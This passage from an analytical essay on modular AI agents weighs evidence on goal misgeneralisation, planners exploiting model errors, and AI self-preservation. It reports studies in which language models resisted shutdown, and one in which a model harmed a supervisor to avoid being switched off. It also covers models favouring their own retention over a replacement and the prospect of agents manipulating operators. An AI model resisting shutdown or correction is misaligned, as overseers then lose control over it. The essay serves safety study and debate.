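The researchers tested the theory on Reacher, a simulated arm with two joints. They report $R^2$, the share of variation that a linear formula explains, where 1 is perfect. When they drew the joint angles from the random process the theorem assumes, $R^2$ reached 0.95 for closely correlated views but was only 0.67 at $\rho = 0.3$. On images from 10,000 episodes in which a trained policy controlled the arm, $R^2$ never exceeded 0.5.

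The figure of 0.5 measures how well the true angles explain the learned numbers. Writing a cost function requires the reverse, predicting the angles from the learned numbers, and those results were better but uneven. With frames eight steps apart, $R^2$ was 0.80 for one joint and 0.78 for the other. With adjacent frames, it was 0.71 and −0.03. A linear formula for the second joint therefore did no better than guessing the average angle, and would have given a penalty on that joint's position almost no information to use.

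Goal-directed behaviour may not be the only cause of the poor results. Klindt and colleagues point out that the policy's data broke several assumptions: the angles were not Gaussian, the two joints changed at different rates, and angles wrapped around at the joint limits. They recommend collecting training data through exploration that resembles an even random walk. That is easy in a simulator but awkward for a delivery robot, which gets most of its data from making deliveries and can't safely wander near stairs. The theorems also cover only how the encoder represents states, and the agent still has to learn how its actions change them.

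### Plans that exploit prediction errors

Even with the right variables, the planner ranks plans by predicted cost, which can be low because a plan is good or because the world model underestimates its cost. A longer search finds more plans of both kinds. *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* (Tian, Wen and Li, 2026) measured how often the search ends in a plan that only looks good.

In a task called Wall, an agent has to go through a door into another room to reach the position shown in a goal image. The planner samples 300 action sequences, keeps the 30 with the lowest predicted cost, samples new sequences near those, and repeats this for 30 rounds. The researchers ran the current plan in the simulator after every round. With DINO-WM, a publicly released world model, the plans solved 56% of 148 problems after 11 rounds but only 39% after 30, although the predicted cost kept falling. The planner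 solved 122 of the problems in at least one round, but its plan after round 30 failed on 64 of those. When the planner ran for 60 rounds, its final plans solved 28% of the problems.

In seven of thirteen combinations of world model, task and planner, the final plan failed on 14% to 68% of the problems that an earlier plan had solved. In the other six, it failed on at most 8%. Replanning helped a lot. An agent that could carry out one plan and then make a second solved 88% of the Wall problems when each search stopped after 10 rounds. But a second plan is little use if the first has already done serious damage, such as making a robot fall down the stairs.

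*Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (2025), which LeCun co-wrote, explains that planners that follow gradients instead of sampling have the same weakness. Its remedy is to keep retraining the world model on the planner's own trajectories, so that the model learns about the unusual actions that planners try.

In all these cases, the system has the right goal but fails to reach it. An error in the cost module or the critic could be worse, because the planner would keep seeking out whatever triggered the error. An observer could reasonably call that the system's goal.

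### Errors in the cost module and the critic

Steven Byrnes, a researcher who works on the motivations of brain-like AI, makes this argument about LeCun's architecture in *LeCun’s “A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*. LeCun suggests that the intrinsic cost could reward an agent for perceiving joy in nearby people, but doesn't say how to compute that reward. Byrnes guesses at a method in which people watch video from the robot's camera and rate how much joy they see. Engineers then train a network to predict the ratings, freeze it, and install it in the cost module.

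The frozen network would then run exactly as built, but Byrnes argues that this wouldn't make the agent kind. An agent that strapped people into beds and gave them heroin could get the highest ratings for joy, company and praise. He gives this as one of countless examples where the ratings would lead to a result nobody wants, not as a forecast.

Byrnes also thinks that better ratings wouldn't be enough. The network learned from a limited set of videos, and the agent will meet situations unlike any of them. Since the planner searches for low costs, it will tend to find situations where the network's cost is too low. In one example, an agent that edits films discovers that certain textures make the network register extreme joy, and it wants to watch these films on a loop. The critic has a similar weakness because it learned to predict costs from past experience but has to judge plans for situations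 that have never occurred. A planner that considers enough strange plans will find some whose costs the critic underestimates. Tian and colleagues found that planners exploit errors in world models in this way, but their experiments did not involve a learned cost network or critic of the kind Byrnes describes.

One reader of the post objected that the cost module would receive the world model's variables rather than raw video. Byrnes accepted that this might make the network's errors less severe, but said people would then have to rate internal states that they can't interpret. He also asked how a cost module that never changes could work with variables that keep changing as the world model learns. The LeJEPA theorem doesn't remove this difficulty, because it doesn't determine the rotation of the variables. A retrained encoder could represent the same quantities perfectly but in a different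 rotation, and the old guardrail would no longer match them.

Another reader answered that "immutable" could just mean "learning very slowly". If the world model also changed slowly, engineers could keep the cost module and its interpretation tools up to date with it, and people would have time to adjust. The reader suggested leaving the model's high-level concepts mostly unchanged for at least five years at a time. This would help with drift but give up much of the learning that LeCun wants from the architecture.

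Byrnes sees some promise in the seemingly simpler approach of penalising unfamiliar plans, but thinks the obvious versions would cripple the agent's ability to learn and invent. There is also some evidence that unfamiliar plans are hard to recognise. Tian and colleagues tried to identify failed plans by how far the predicted end state was from the training data, and this worked no better than chance. The planner had already selected plans whose predicted outcome looked like success.

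Byrnes's stronger claim is that the intrinsic cost LeCun sketches would almost definitely lead to AI that wants to kill people. This depends on his guess about how the module would work and on the agent being extremely capable, so it is hard to assess from a position paper. His more modest claim is that nobody has written down an intrinsic cost that gives strong reason to expect good behaviour from such an agent. Neither the replies nor LeCun's description of the module, which is a handful of suggested drives, offers a counterexample.

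### Goals that training leaves open

A trained policy can acquire a goal of its own even when the reward has no errors. The standard demonstration is an agent trained on the game CoinRun that ran past the coin. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) had introduced the game to test whether agents could handle unseen levels, and this agent handled them well.

An agent's success rate can hide the failure. In *CoinRun* (2023), a replication named after the game, the agent trained on 100,000 levels got the randomly placed coin in 59% of test levels. A baseline agent got it in 55.5%, because the coin is often in the agent's path. The small difference plausibly comes from the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

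Langosco and colleagues found similar failures in mazes. When a piece of cheese was always in the top right corner during training, the agent later went to that corner wherever the cheese was. When training varied the cheese's position within an area near the corner, the agent still relied on location until that area was quite large. In another game, the agent needed keys to open chests, and only the chests earned a reward. It trained on levels with twice as many chests as keys, where collecting every key was a good strategy. In levels with twice as many keys as chests, it went out of its way to collect keys it couldn't use, pursuing an instrumental goal even when doing so brought no further benefit.

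*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) suggests that training fails to correct such habits because it averages over levels. If the coin is somewhere unusual in one level out of 1,000, an agent that always runs right loses at most 0.1% of the average reward, so training does little to change it. The paper proposes minimising the agent's worst expected regret instead, where regret is how far the agent's reward falls short of the best possible policy's. Training then concentrates on the levels where the agent does worst, including the unusual one. The paper proves that this is robust to goal misgeneralisation under its assumptions, but the method still needs a source of levels in which the two goals require different behaviour.

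#### Evidence from 2026

*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* studied what happens when designers change the goal partway through training. Its agents learned to walk through mazes to an object with a certain shape and colour, and most then trained on a second object. The researchers tested each agent in mazes with two objects. Training had never taught the agents to choose between these objects, but their choices were fairly consistent. In about 90% of the pairs the researchers had set aside, a single score per object correctly predicted which object an agent would reach more often.

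Shape usually influenced the agents' choices more than colour did. The agents also kept some preference for the first object's features after training on the second, and the order of the two stages sometimes made a large difference. For the delivery robot, this suggests that retraining a policy with $w = 100$ might not completely erase what it learned with $w = 20$. The agents were small networks in a toy setting, and the researchers could predict much of their behaviour from their training history.

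Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, deliberately built a more extreme failure into language models. They fine-tuned a small model on answers from two invented characters. "Alice" answered multiple-choice questions labeled A correctly and refused to answer those labeled B, while "Bob" did the reverse. The model learned to play each character about half the time. The researchers then used reinforcement learning on A questions only, rewarding correct answers. This trained the model to play Alice, including her refusals on B questions. Accuracy on A questions rose from 40% to 63%, and accuracy on B questions fell from 40% to zero, even though the questions differed only in their labels.

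The researchers explain this with a simplified model in which the system is a weighted mixture of fixed policies:

$$\pi_w(y \mid x) = \sum_i w_i\,\pi_i(y \mid x)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the answer and $w_i$ the weight of policy $i$. They prove that training to increase the average reward drives the weight of every policy with less than the highest reward towards zero. If several policies tie for the highest reward, those that start with more weight grow relative to the others. In CoinRun, "get the coin" and "go right" tie throughout training, so in this model the winner would depend on which one started with more weight. Real networks don't consist of fixed policies, and Barzdukas and colleagues don't expect their examples to resemble natural failures closely. They show that behaviour can get worse elsewhere even when the reward is correct and the score is rising, but not how often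 this happens in ordinary training.

Training could also produce a planner inside a network that nobody designed to plan. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger et al., 2019) sets out this theory of learned inner optimisers. On varied tasks, a general procedure that searches for good actions may be a more compact solution than a long list of habits, so training may favour it. The search needs a criterion for judging actions, and training checks this criterion only through the behaviour it produces, so the criterion may differ from the reward. In the most worrying version, the system models its own training and behaves well to avoid modification, then acts on its own criterion later. Langosco and colleagues stress that their experiments don't demonstrate any of this, since an agent can pursue the wrong goal without an internal search. Byrnes thinks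 a planner hidden inside the world model is unlikely in architectures like LeCun's, and that designers could take effective precautions against it.

### Modules that train together

The faults described so far have had fairly clear locations, but faults are harder to locate if engineers train the modules together, because each module can then adapt to the goal and to the others' weaknesses. Google DeepMind's game-playing program MuZero, for example, plans with a world model that it learns jointly with a policy network and a value network. As *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains, the training checks only the predicted reward, the predicted value and the policy, so the world model's states don't have to match the real states of the game.

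This is efficient, since the world model doesn't have to represent details that never affect the score. But it means that the world model already contains information about the goal. Suppose a delivery robot is trained this way and wet carpets never affect its reward. Its world model might not record whether the carpet is wet. In that case, if the designers later added a penalty for leaving wet tracks, the planner would have no prediction of wet tracks to apply it to.

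*Visualizing MuZero Models* (2021) found that the states MuZero predicts usually drift away from the ones it computes from actual observations. *What model does MuZero learn?* (He, 2023) found that the world model does badly at evaluating policies it wasn't trained on. MuZero's policy network compensates by steering the search towards actions that the model predicts more accurately. The search therefore depends on which actions the policy network favours as well as on the reward, so replacing only the reward function would not guarantee that the other parts adapt to the new reward.

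Modules that are separate in a diagram can still mix in this way. *Is a Modular Architecture Enough?* (2022) trained about 20,000 models on tasks with known rules and found that modules trained together did not specialise well in different rules. *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization* (Béna and Goodman, 2021) connected two small networks and found that they took on distinct functions only if there were extremely few connections between them. In *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules* (2026), forcing a network's weights into separate clusters reduced accuracy without giving the clusters meaningful roles. Making groups of neurons compete for inputs worked better. These experiments did not involve goal modules, so they are only indirect evidence, but they suggest that modules need a narrow interface or separate training objectives before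 engineers can trust their labels. LeCun's intrinsic cost is safer in this respect because it isn't trained, but the critic, world model and policy network in his design all are.

### Which faults are easier to find and repair

A modular design still helps engineers find and correct faults. On the Wall task, Tian and colleagues traced the failures to an error in the released training data. For each unit of action, the agent moved two units in the images but only one in the stored positions. Trained on both, the world model underestimated by half how far an action would move the agent's position, so the planner chose actions that were too large. Fine-tuning the world model on corrected positions raised the share of problems solved from 39% to 82%, without changes to the cost function or the planner's search procedure.

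They also found a repair that doesn't require knowing the cause. A small extra network looks at two consecutive predicted states and estimates the total action that would lead from one to the other. The planner adds a penalty if this estimate differs from the total action in the plan. With this check, the plans solved 76% of the problems without retraining the world model. But the check doesn't suit every system, and on a task called PushT, where one planner had rarely lost solved problems, success fell from 67% to 52%.

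*Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a related fix for agents that propose their own intermediate targets. A separate estimator evaluates each target and can reject a bad one before the agent pursues it. The CoinRun agent, by contrast, had no separate list of targets to inspect, and the fix was to train the whole policy on more varied levels.

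Despite his criticism, Byrnes also thinks separate parts matter. The world model and the critic may each be an unreadable mass of numbers, but engineers know where each one is, what role it plays and how it learns. One reader replied that the labels could mislead, because an actor or critic may develop planning abilities and a world model of its own. That is a good reason to test the parts, and keeping them separate makes some useful tests possible.

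For example, suppose the delivery robot's planner predicts an average cost of 12 for the corridor, but the actual average over several hundred trips is 20. At $w = 100$, this would happen if the true risk of damage were 10% instead of the predicted 2%, so engineers should examine the world model. If the planner predicts 12 for the corridor and 16 for the stairs and the robot takes the stairs anyway, they should check the search, or whether the policy network acted without planning. A single network that maps camera images to movements would give them no predicted costs to compare.

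Comparing the predicted cost with the actual cost can't reveal a gap in the specification. If the robot leaves the fire door open, both costs can be 12, and the engineers will learn of the problem only when someone notices the door. They can then fix it by adding one term to the formula, if the world model tracks doors.

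## Can self-preservation be built in, and does it arise without being built in?

The delivery robot's cost function already contains a little self-preservation, because it counts damage, which can lead the robot to take the longer, safer corridor. LeCun's suggested cost terms for low energy and excessive force would work similarly. But these terms protect only the robot's body. If someone switches the robot off at the charging station, it is undamaged and fully charged, so neither the damage term nor the energy term gives it a reason to resist.

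### Drives that designers build in

Animals survive by keeping quantities such as body temperature and blood sugar close to a preferred level, the set point. Biologists call this homeostasis. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, turned it into a reward function. They write an animal's internal state at time $t$ as a list $H_t$ of quantities $h_{i,t}$, each with a set point $h_i^*$, and define its drive as the distance from the set points:

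$$D(H_t) = \sqrt[m]{\sum_{i=1}^{N} \lvert h_i^* - h_{i,t} \rvert^n}$$

Here $m$ and $n$ are adjustable parameters. If an outcome changes the internal state by $K_t$, its reward is the reduction in drive:

$$r(H_t, K_t) = D(H_t) - D(H_t + K_t)$$

Suppose the delivery robot regulates only its battery, measured in tenths of a full charge, with a set point of 8. With $n = 4$ and $m = 2$, the drive is the square of the shortfall. Charging from 5 to 6 reduces the drive from 9 to 4, for a reward of 5. Charging from 7 to 8 earns a reward of only 1, and charging from 8 to 9 earns −1 because it pushes the battery past the set point. *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding*, which applies the formula to salt appetite, makes the same point about animals already at their set point. Needs also interact. If the robot also regulates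 its motor temperature and the motor is three units too hot, the reward for charging from 5 to 6 falls from 5 to about 2.9.

An agent that maximises this reward also keeps its internal state stable. Keramati and Gutkin prove this in continuous time for agents that discount later rewards. In discrete steps, with a discount factor $\gamma$ below 1, the total reward is

$$\sum_{t \ge 0} \gamma^t r_t = D(H_0) - (1-\gamma) \sum_{t \ge 0} \gamma^t D(H_{t+1})$$

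The agent can't change its starting drive $D(H_0)$, so it can raise the total only by keeping later drives low. This incentive depends on discounting. If the robot's drive rises from 4 to 9 and falls back to 4, the two rewards are −5 and 5. Without discounting they cancel, so letting the battery run down doesn't lower the total as long as the robot recharges later. At $\gamma = 0.9$ the total is −5 + 4.5 = −0.5, which is worse than the 0 the robot would get by keeping its drive at 4.

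The reward can also teach an agent to act before any shortage appears. Keramati and Gutkin modelled an older experiment in which animals received ethanol, which lowers body temperature, after a distinctive cue. The drop became smaller over eight days. On the ninth day the animals got the cue without the ethanol, and their temperature rose above normal. Their simulated agent, which could respond to the cue or do nothing, learned the same response. A robot with a battery drive might learn to charge before a long trip.

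Whether such a robot would resist being switched off depends on how its designers score time spent off. If they count no drive for that time, a robot with a constant small shortfall has a lower total drive when it is off. If they make running itself a regulated quantity, with "on" as the set point, switching the robot off raises its drive, so it has a built-in reason to prevent that.

In *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines*, Kingson Man and the neuroscientist Antonio Damasio (2019) argue that an intelligent agent in an unpredictable world should have its own "meta-goal of self-preservation", as living things do. They propose robots that regulate their bodies through a process like homeostasis. These robots might acquire an equivalent of feelings, which would motivate them and help them evaluate what to do. To notice threats, such a robot has to sense its own internal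 state, as Science News' *A will to survive might take AI to the next level* explains, and soft robotics could provide the materials. Man and Damasio expect these machines to work better across a range of environments, but this is a prediction about a proposed class of robots. The more weight a robot gives to its own condition, the more often it will put that condition ahead of an assigned task, such as delivering a parcel.

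Engineers can also train self-preservation into a language model. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) describes fine-tuning a model on answers that treat its continued operation as worth preserving. In one answer, to the question "Are you alive?", the model says that it is not biologically alive but that shutdown would lose accumulated context and unfinished work. The researchers then tested such models in 36 new scenarios, such as shutdown and replacement, with conversations of up to eight turns. A judge scored self-preserving reasoning or actions from 1 to 10 and gave one conversation an 8 because the model clearly argued for its own survival, though without refusing or deceiving anyone. So the training carried over to new situations, at least in what the model argued for.

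### Survival as a means to an end

A robot may act to stay on even if nobody programmed it to value staying on. Suppose a delivery is worth 1, and there is a probability of 0.3 that someone will switch the robot off before it arrives. The robot can prevent the shutdown, but doing so subtracts 0.1 from the value. Its expected value is 0.7 if it does nothing and 1 − 0.1 = 0.9 if it prevents the shutdown, because the delivery is then certain. A planner that maximises expected value will therefore prevent the shutdown, although its formula has no term for survival.

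This requires a world model that predicts the shutdown and a planner that considers ways to prevent it. The expected loss from preventing the shutdown must also be smaller than the expected loss from the shutdown itself, which is 0.3 here. After the last delivery of the day, a shutdown would cause no loss, so the same planner would let people switch it off. A robot with a built-in drive to keep running would still have a reason to resist then.

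The computer scientist Stuart Russell illustrates the argument with a robot that has to fetch coffee, which it can't do if it is dead. Stephen Omohundro argued in 2008 that capable agents with very different goals would tend to protect themselves for this kind of reason. In 2012 the philosopher Nick Bostrom stated the general idea, called instrumental convergence, that some instrumental goals would help an agent achieve a wide range of final goals in many different situations.

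However, an agent may have several goals, and self-preservation can help one while hurting another. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects that the argument needs assumptions about what an agent's goals are and how it weighs them. For example, if the robot's formula also deducts 0.25 for defying people who want it to stop, prevention yields 0.65 and doing nothing yields 0.7, so the robot does nothing. But the designers have to get the size of this deduction right. For a delivery worth 10, prevention yields 9.9 before the deduction and doing nothing yields 7, so a deduction of 0.25 would be far too small to change the robot's choice.

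Another philosopher, Elliott Thornley, proved a more general result in 2024. In his setup, an agent can press a shutdown button, leave it alone, or try to prevent anyone from pressing it. Under six assumptions, the agent reliably tries to prevent the button from being pressed if it prefers what it expects to happen with the button unpressed. If it prefers what it expects after a shutdown, it presses the button itself. One assumption is that the agent cares only about the results, not about whether it has interfered with the button.

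Thorstad argues that this assumption becomes implausible once a person has asked the agent to shut down. His dog would rather eat something disgusting than leave it, but drops it when told to. An agent that cares about people's wishes could similarly prefer to keep running in general but prefer to stop when asked. The request also gives the agent evidence about the value of continuing. If the robot infers from it that the delivery is as likely to do harm worth −1 as good worth 1, carrying on has an expected value of zero, so preventing the shutdown at a loss of 0.1 makes no sense. Some designs for making systems accept shutdown rely on the system treating the request as evidence in this way.

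The reply works for agents that respect requests or learn from them. Thorstad thinks people who predict catastrophe have to show that future agents would do neither. But an engineer who wants to rely on the off switch needs evidence that a particular agent does at least one, and the agent's stated goal of delivering parcels isn't evidence of either.

### The power-seeking theorem

The delivery example uses one goal and convenient numbers. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) asked in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* how many goals would make it best to avoid shutdown. Their agent acts in an environment with a finite number of states and always knows which one it is in. A reward function gives each state a number, and the agent follows an optimal policy for that function. Shutdown is a terminal state, which the agent can never leave.

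Suppose a robot can stay forever in any of three states: off, in the mailroom, or in the workshop. The rewards 1, 0.5 and 0 can be assigned to these states in six ways. "Off" gets the highest reward in two of them, so a robot that maximises its average reward avoids shutdown in the other four. With 1,000 such states, it would avoid shutdown in 99.9% of the arrangements. When Turner and colleagues say that avoiding shutdown is optimal for "most" reward functions, they mean most of the arrangements produced by shuffling any given reward function's values among the states. Their theorem also covers environments with chance events and agents that move through a cycle of states, if the environment has certain symmetries.

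Turner and colleagues define an agent's power as its ability to achieve a range of goals. If rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1, being stuck in one state is worth 1/2 on average, while being able to choose which of two states to stay in is worth 2/3, the expected value of the larger of two random numbers. Staying switched on keeps options open, so it tends to give an agent more power. In Pac-Man, a player who runs into a ghost can reach only the "game over" state, while the other directions lead to thousands of possible futures. Most reward functions therefore favour staying alive, even though most are nothing like the game's real score. Turner and colleagues conclude that agents that maximise average reward would generally stop people from deactivating them, if physically possible.

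This may not predict how trained systems behave, because trained policies are rarely optimal and agents can't observe the whole environment in most real tasks. Turner and colleagues acknowledge both points and expect their main conclusions to carry over, but they leave the proof to future work. The shutdown result also concerns agents that maximise their average reward over an unlimited future. A robot that optimises only for the next few minutes may gain little from the options that survival would give it later.

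The count is an even weaker guide because designers don't choose reward functions at random. They could give "off" the highest reward at the end of the working day. Turner and colleagues accept that designers usually try to specify a good reward, but warn that it may be hard to find one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking. A trained policy also may not pursue the reward at all, as when the CoinRun agent ran past the coin.

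In 2023 Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar extended the argument to trained agents. They assumed that training fixes an agent's behaviour in the states it visited and leaves every reward function that fits this behaviour equally likely. Suppose the agent then meets a new situation where it can shut down or move to other unfamiliar states. For every reward function that favours shutdown, swapping two rewards gives an equally likely one that favours staying on. The more states the agent can move to, the less likely shutdown is to be optimal, provided the agent gives enough weight to later rewards.

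Thorstad rejects the assumption of equal likelihood. Someone who finds an unattended albino snake knows not to steal it, even if the situation is new, and having more bad options doesn't make them more likely to steal it. He argues that current AI systems also learn features, such as what theft is, that they can apply in new situations. The maze experiments in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* partly support him, because the agents' choices between new pairs of objects probably would not have been so predictable if every goal that fitted the training had been equally likely. But nobody had specified the preferences behind those choices, so generalisation can be predictable without being what the designers wanted.

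The theorem does show that avoiding shutdown doesn't require a survival instinct. How often real systems do it is a question for experiments.

### Tests on language models

A language model that resists shutdown might have a drive to keep running that it acquired in training. It might reason, like the delivery planner, that it can't finish its task if it stops. It might imitate people or fictional machines under threat. Or it might be confused about what the user wants. Resistance that comes from a drive should continue after the task is finished, while resistance that comes from reasoning about the task should end with it. Imitation should depend on the role or story in the prompt, and resistance caused by confusion should disappear when the instructions are clear.

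#### Palisade's tests and Google DeepMind's reply

The best-known tests come from Palisade Research, an organisation that studies dangerous AI behaviour. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues there gave thirteen models a list of maths problems. Partway through, the models learned that requesting the next problem would shut them down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems. According to Thorstad, three of the most capable models (OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, and xAI's Grok 4) resisted in 88% to 95% of runs.

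An instruction to comply with shutdown reduced resistance to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted in 67% of runs when clearly told that shutdown took priority over the current task, but in only 2% when told that it took priority over "literally any other instruction". Thorstad thinks most of the results for the other twelve models may be evidence against widespread resistance. That is fair for the runs with clear instructions, but o3 and GPT-5 resisted about as often as Grok 4 in the runs without such instructions.

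*Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, by Google DeepMind's interpretability team, argues that the resistance comes from confusion about the instructions. The team built a similar test and ran Gemini 2.5 Pro 1,000 times under each set of instructions. When the instructions didn't mention shutdown in advance, the model complied in 7% of runs. This figure can't be compared directly with Palisade's, because the team counted anything other than immediate compliance as a failure, even handing in the answers early. When the instructions warned of a possible shutdown and told the model to comply, it did so in 84% of runs. When they also said that shutdown took priority over everything else and explained how to comply, it complied in every run.

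Compliance stayed at 100% when the model learned that it would be wiped and replaced. The same two sets of instructions eliminated resistance in o3 and o4-mini, over 500 runs each. In a control test, all three models complied every time when the shutdown message came only after they had submitted their answers. Zero failures in 1,000 runs is still compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 0.3%, and Google DeepMind acknowledges that there could be rare cases of resistance, or a mild preference for survival, that this test can't detect.

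The control test is strong evidence against a powerful drive to keep running, since such a drive should also have appeared after the task was finished. It doesn't distinguish confusion from instrumental reasoning, because both explanations depend on an unfinished task, which the control removes. Clearer instructions don't distinguish them either. Once a model knows that shutdown outranks the maths, finishing the maths is no longer what the user most wants, so a model reasoning about how to succeed should comply, as should one that had only been confused.

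Readers argued about this in the comments on the post. One thought that models do recognise survival as useful for their tasks but, for now, care more about explicit instructions. This reader argued that people can't write an instruction against every harmful shortcut, and that training on longer tasks will strengthen the reasoning about survival. A second commenter distinguished narrow instrumental reasoning, which serves the task at hand, from a general tendency to preserve oneself that training might instil, and thought that instruction-following plus the narrow reasoning explained all the results. The first reader answered that the narrow reasoning was exactly the concern, since it would recur in task after task. The two largely agree about what the models did but disagree about whether it will become a more general tendency, which these tests can't settle.

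When Gemini had no advance warning, a third of the runs in which it failed to comply included reasoning about whether the shutdown message was part of the puzzle. With the first warning, it failed much less often, but 89% of those failures included such reasoning. The team also tried Palisade's clarified instructions in its test and found them less effective than its own, so exact wording matters a great deal. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) reports that Palisade tested a robot in December 2025 and again saw some resistance despite instructions that allowed shutdown. This extends the finding beyond simulated computers, but it is unclear how binding "allowed" was, so the same dispute could arise.

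#### Anthropic's agentic misalignment study

Anthropic's June 2025 study put models in fictional company settings. In one case that Thorstad describes, Claude 4 read emails revealing a supervisor's plan to shut it down that afternoon and took harmful action against the supervisor to prevent the shutdown. According to a passage from Anthropic's report reprinted in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026), models from every major provider tested showed at least some willingness to cause harm when they had enough autonomy and faced obstacles to their goals. Anthropic attributed this to deliberate strategic reasoning rather than confusion or error. At the time, it knew of no such cases in real use.

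If the models' written reasoning reflects how they chose their actions, this favours the instrumental explanation over confusion. It is weaker evidence against imitation, because a threatened character in a story who discovers damaging information about an opponent often uses it, and a model trained on human writing could reproduce both the act and the strategic reasoning behind it. To distinguish imitation from instrumental reasoning, researchers would have to vary the story while keeping the threat and the goal the same.

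#### Judging one's own replacement

In *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026) showed 23 models the test scores of two AI systems and asked whether a company should replace the first with the second, which scored slightly better on average. Each model answered once as the system in use and once as the proposed replacement. The researchers counted how often a model recommended keeping the old system when answering as that system, but recommended replacing it when answering as the new one.

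Across 1,000 scenarios, the rate was above 40% for 13 of the models. It ranged from 3.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 77.7% for a version of Grok 4 Fast without extended reasoning. Models typically cited switching costs when they were the system in use and dismissed those costs when they were the replacement. The inconsistency was most common when the scores were close.

Models in a neutral role also often kept the old system when the difference was small, which is reasonable caution. But their neutral answers mostly agreed with the ones they gave as the replacement, and often differed from the ones they gave as the system in use. Migliarini and colleagues therefore attribute the bias mainly to the role that faces replacement. Instructing the model to accept replacement cut the rate from 76.6% to 32.1% for one Qwen model, and from 33.2% to 3.2% for its reasoning version.

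These results fit imitation at least as well as a drive to survive. The "self" in each question is a role assigned by the prompt, and the model argues for whichever system it is playing, as a salesperson would. Describing the replacement as a fine-tuned version of the old system lowered the rate, which also suggests that the framing matters. With real product names and scores, Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed to be replaced by nearly any competitor, including weaker ones, so a low rate doesn't prove good judgement either. Migliarini and colleagues say that they measured choices and not the motives behind them.

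#### Interrupting real work

Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026), in *ShutdownMod*, ran the broadest of these tests, with seven recent models and 63,000 trials. They inserted a shutdown request at various points in recordings of programming work and logged the model's next response. The recordings came from two benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench 2, and from real developers' sessions. Models could check a digital signature to see whether the request came from the authorised operator. They failed to comply in 0.8% of trials on SWE-bench, 3.6% on Terminal-Bench and 1.4% in the developer sessions.

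The researchers also ran the benchmark tests without the signature check, and planted fake requests in files that the models read while working. The results on Terminal-Bench were:

| Model | Failed to comply, with check | Failed to comply, without check | Stopped for fake requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
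| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

The difference between 23% and 0% suggests that Fable 5 doubted who sent the request. Ignoring an unverified request can be the right choice, since a model that obeys every instruction to stop is easy to sabotage. A tester who saw only the second column would mistake some of this caution for resistance.

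Doubt about the sender doesn't explain all the failures. In the developer sessions, 61% of failures came after the model had confirmed that the request was genuine, though these made up less than 1% of all trials in those sessions. When Biyani and colleagues sorted the failures by the models' stated reasons, putting the task first accounted for 12% to 26%, depending on the dataset, and being nearly finished for another 5% to 14%. Kimi treated a warning about its token budget as a deadline and wrote that it needed to "quickly apply the fix before running out of budget". These reasons fit instrumental reasoning and confusion. None of the named categories concerns survival, but up to 17% of failures fall under "other", and about half the SWE-bench failures came with no stated reason. In all three datasets, models failed least often when told that the task itself had been cancelled, as one would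 expect if the unfinished task was a large part of the cause.

The low rates don't show that newer models are safer than those Palisade tested, because the tasks and the definitions of failure differ. The tests also cover only goals stated in the prompt, and a goal acquired in training might lead to more resistance. Finally, the tests begin after the shutdown request arrives, so they miss anything an agent does before then. The delivery robot gets its 0.9 by acting earlier, and Biyani and colleagues point out that an agent that manipulated its operator into never requesting a shutdown would score as fully compliant.

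## Can modules be used to limit a goal or leave it out?

A delivery robot that disables its off switch to finish a delivery may have no faulty parts, since its formula and its predictions can both be correct. Designers who want to prevent this can change what the robot loses when it is shut down, rank obedience above deliveries, or train the robot not to care how long it runs. They can also build a system that only makes predictions and has no goal that a shutdown could prevent it from achieving.

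Researchers call an agent corrigible if it lets people correct it. Nate Soares and colleagues gave the standard definition in 2015. As Thorstad restates it, a corrigible agent tolerates or assists its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off, and doesn't manipulate or deceive them. It also tends to repair safety measures, such as a shutdown button, if they break, and it preserves the programmers' ability to correct it as it changes. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (Holtman, 2019) specifies that the people correcting the agent must be authorised, because a robot that anyone can reprogram is not safe.

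Corrigibility is appealing because designers don't have to get the goal right the first time. If they forget to put fire doors in the cost function, a corrigible robot will let them add the missing term later.

### Utility indifference: paying the robot for a shutdown

Stuart Armstrong proposed utility indifference in 2010. As *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) explains it, an agent that shuts down should receive the reward it estimates it would have received if it had kept running.

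In the earlier example, the robot had a 0.3 chance of losing a delivery worth 1. It expected 0.7 if it left the switch alone and 0.9 if it disabled it. With the correction, a shutdown also pays 1, so leaving the switch alone is worth

$$0.7 \times 1 + 0.3 \times 1 = 1$$

and disabling it is still worth 0.9. The robot no longer has a motive to interfere. Unlike a fixed penalty for disobedience, the payment grows with the value of the delivery.

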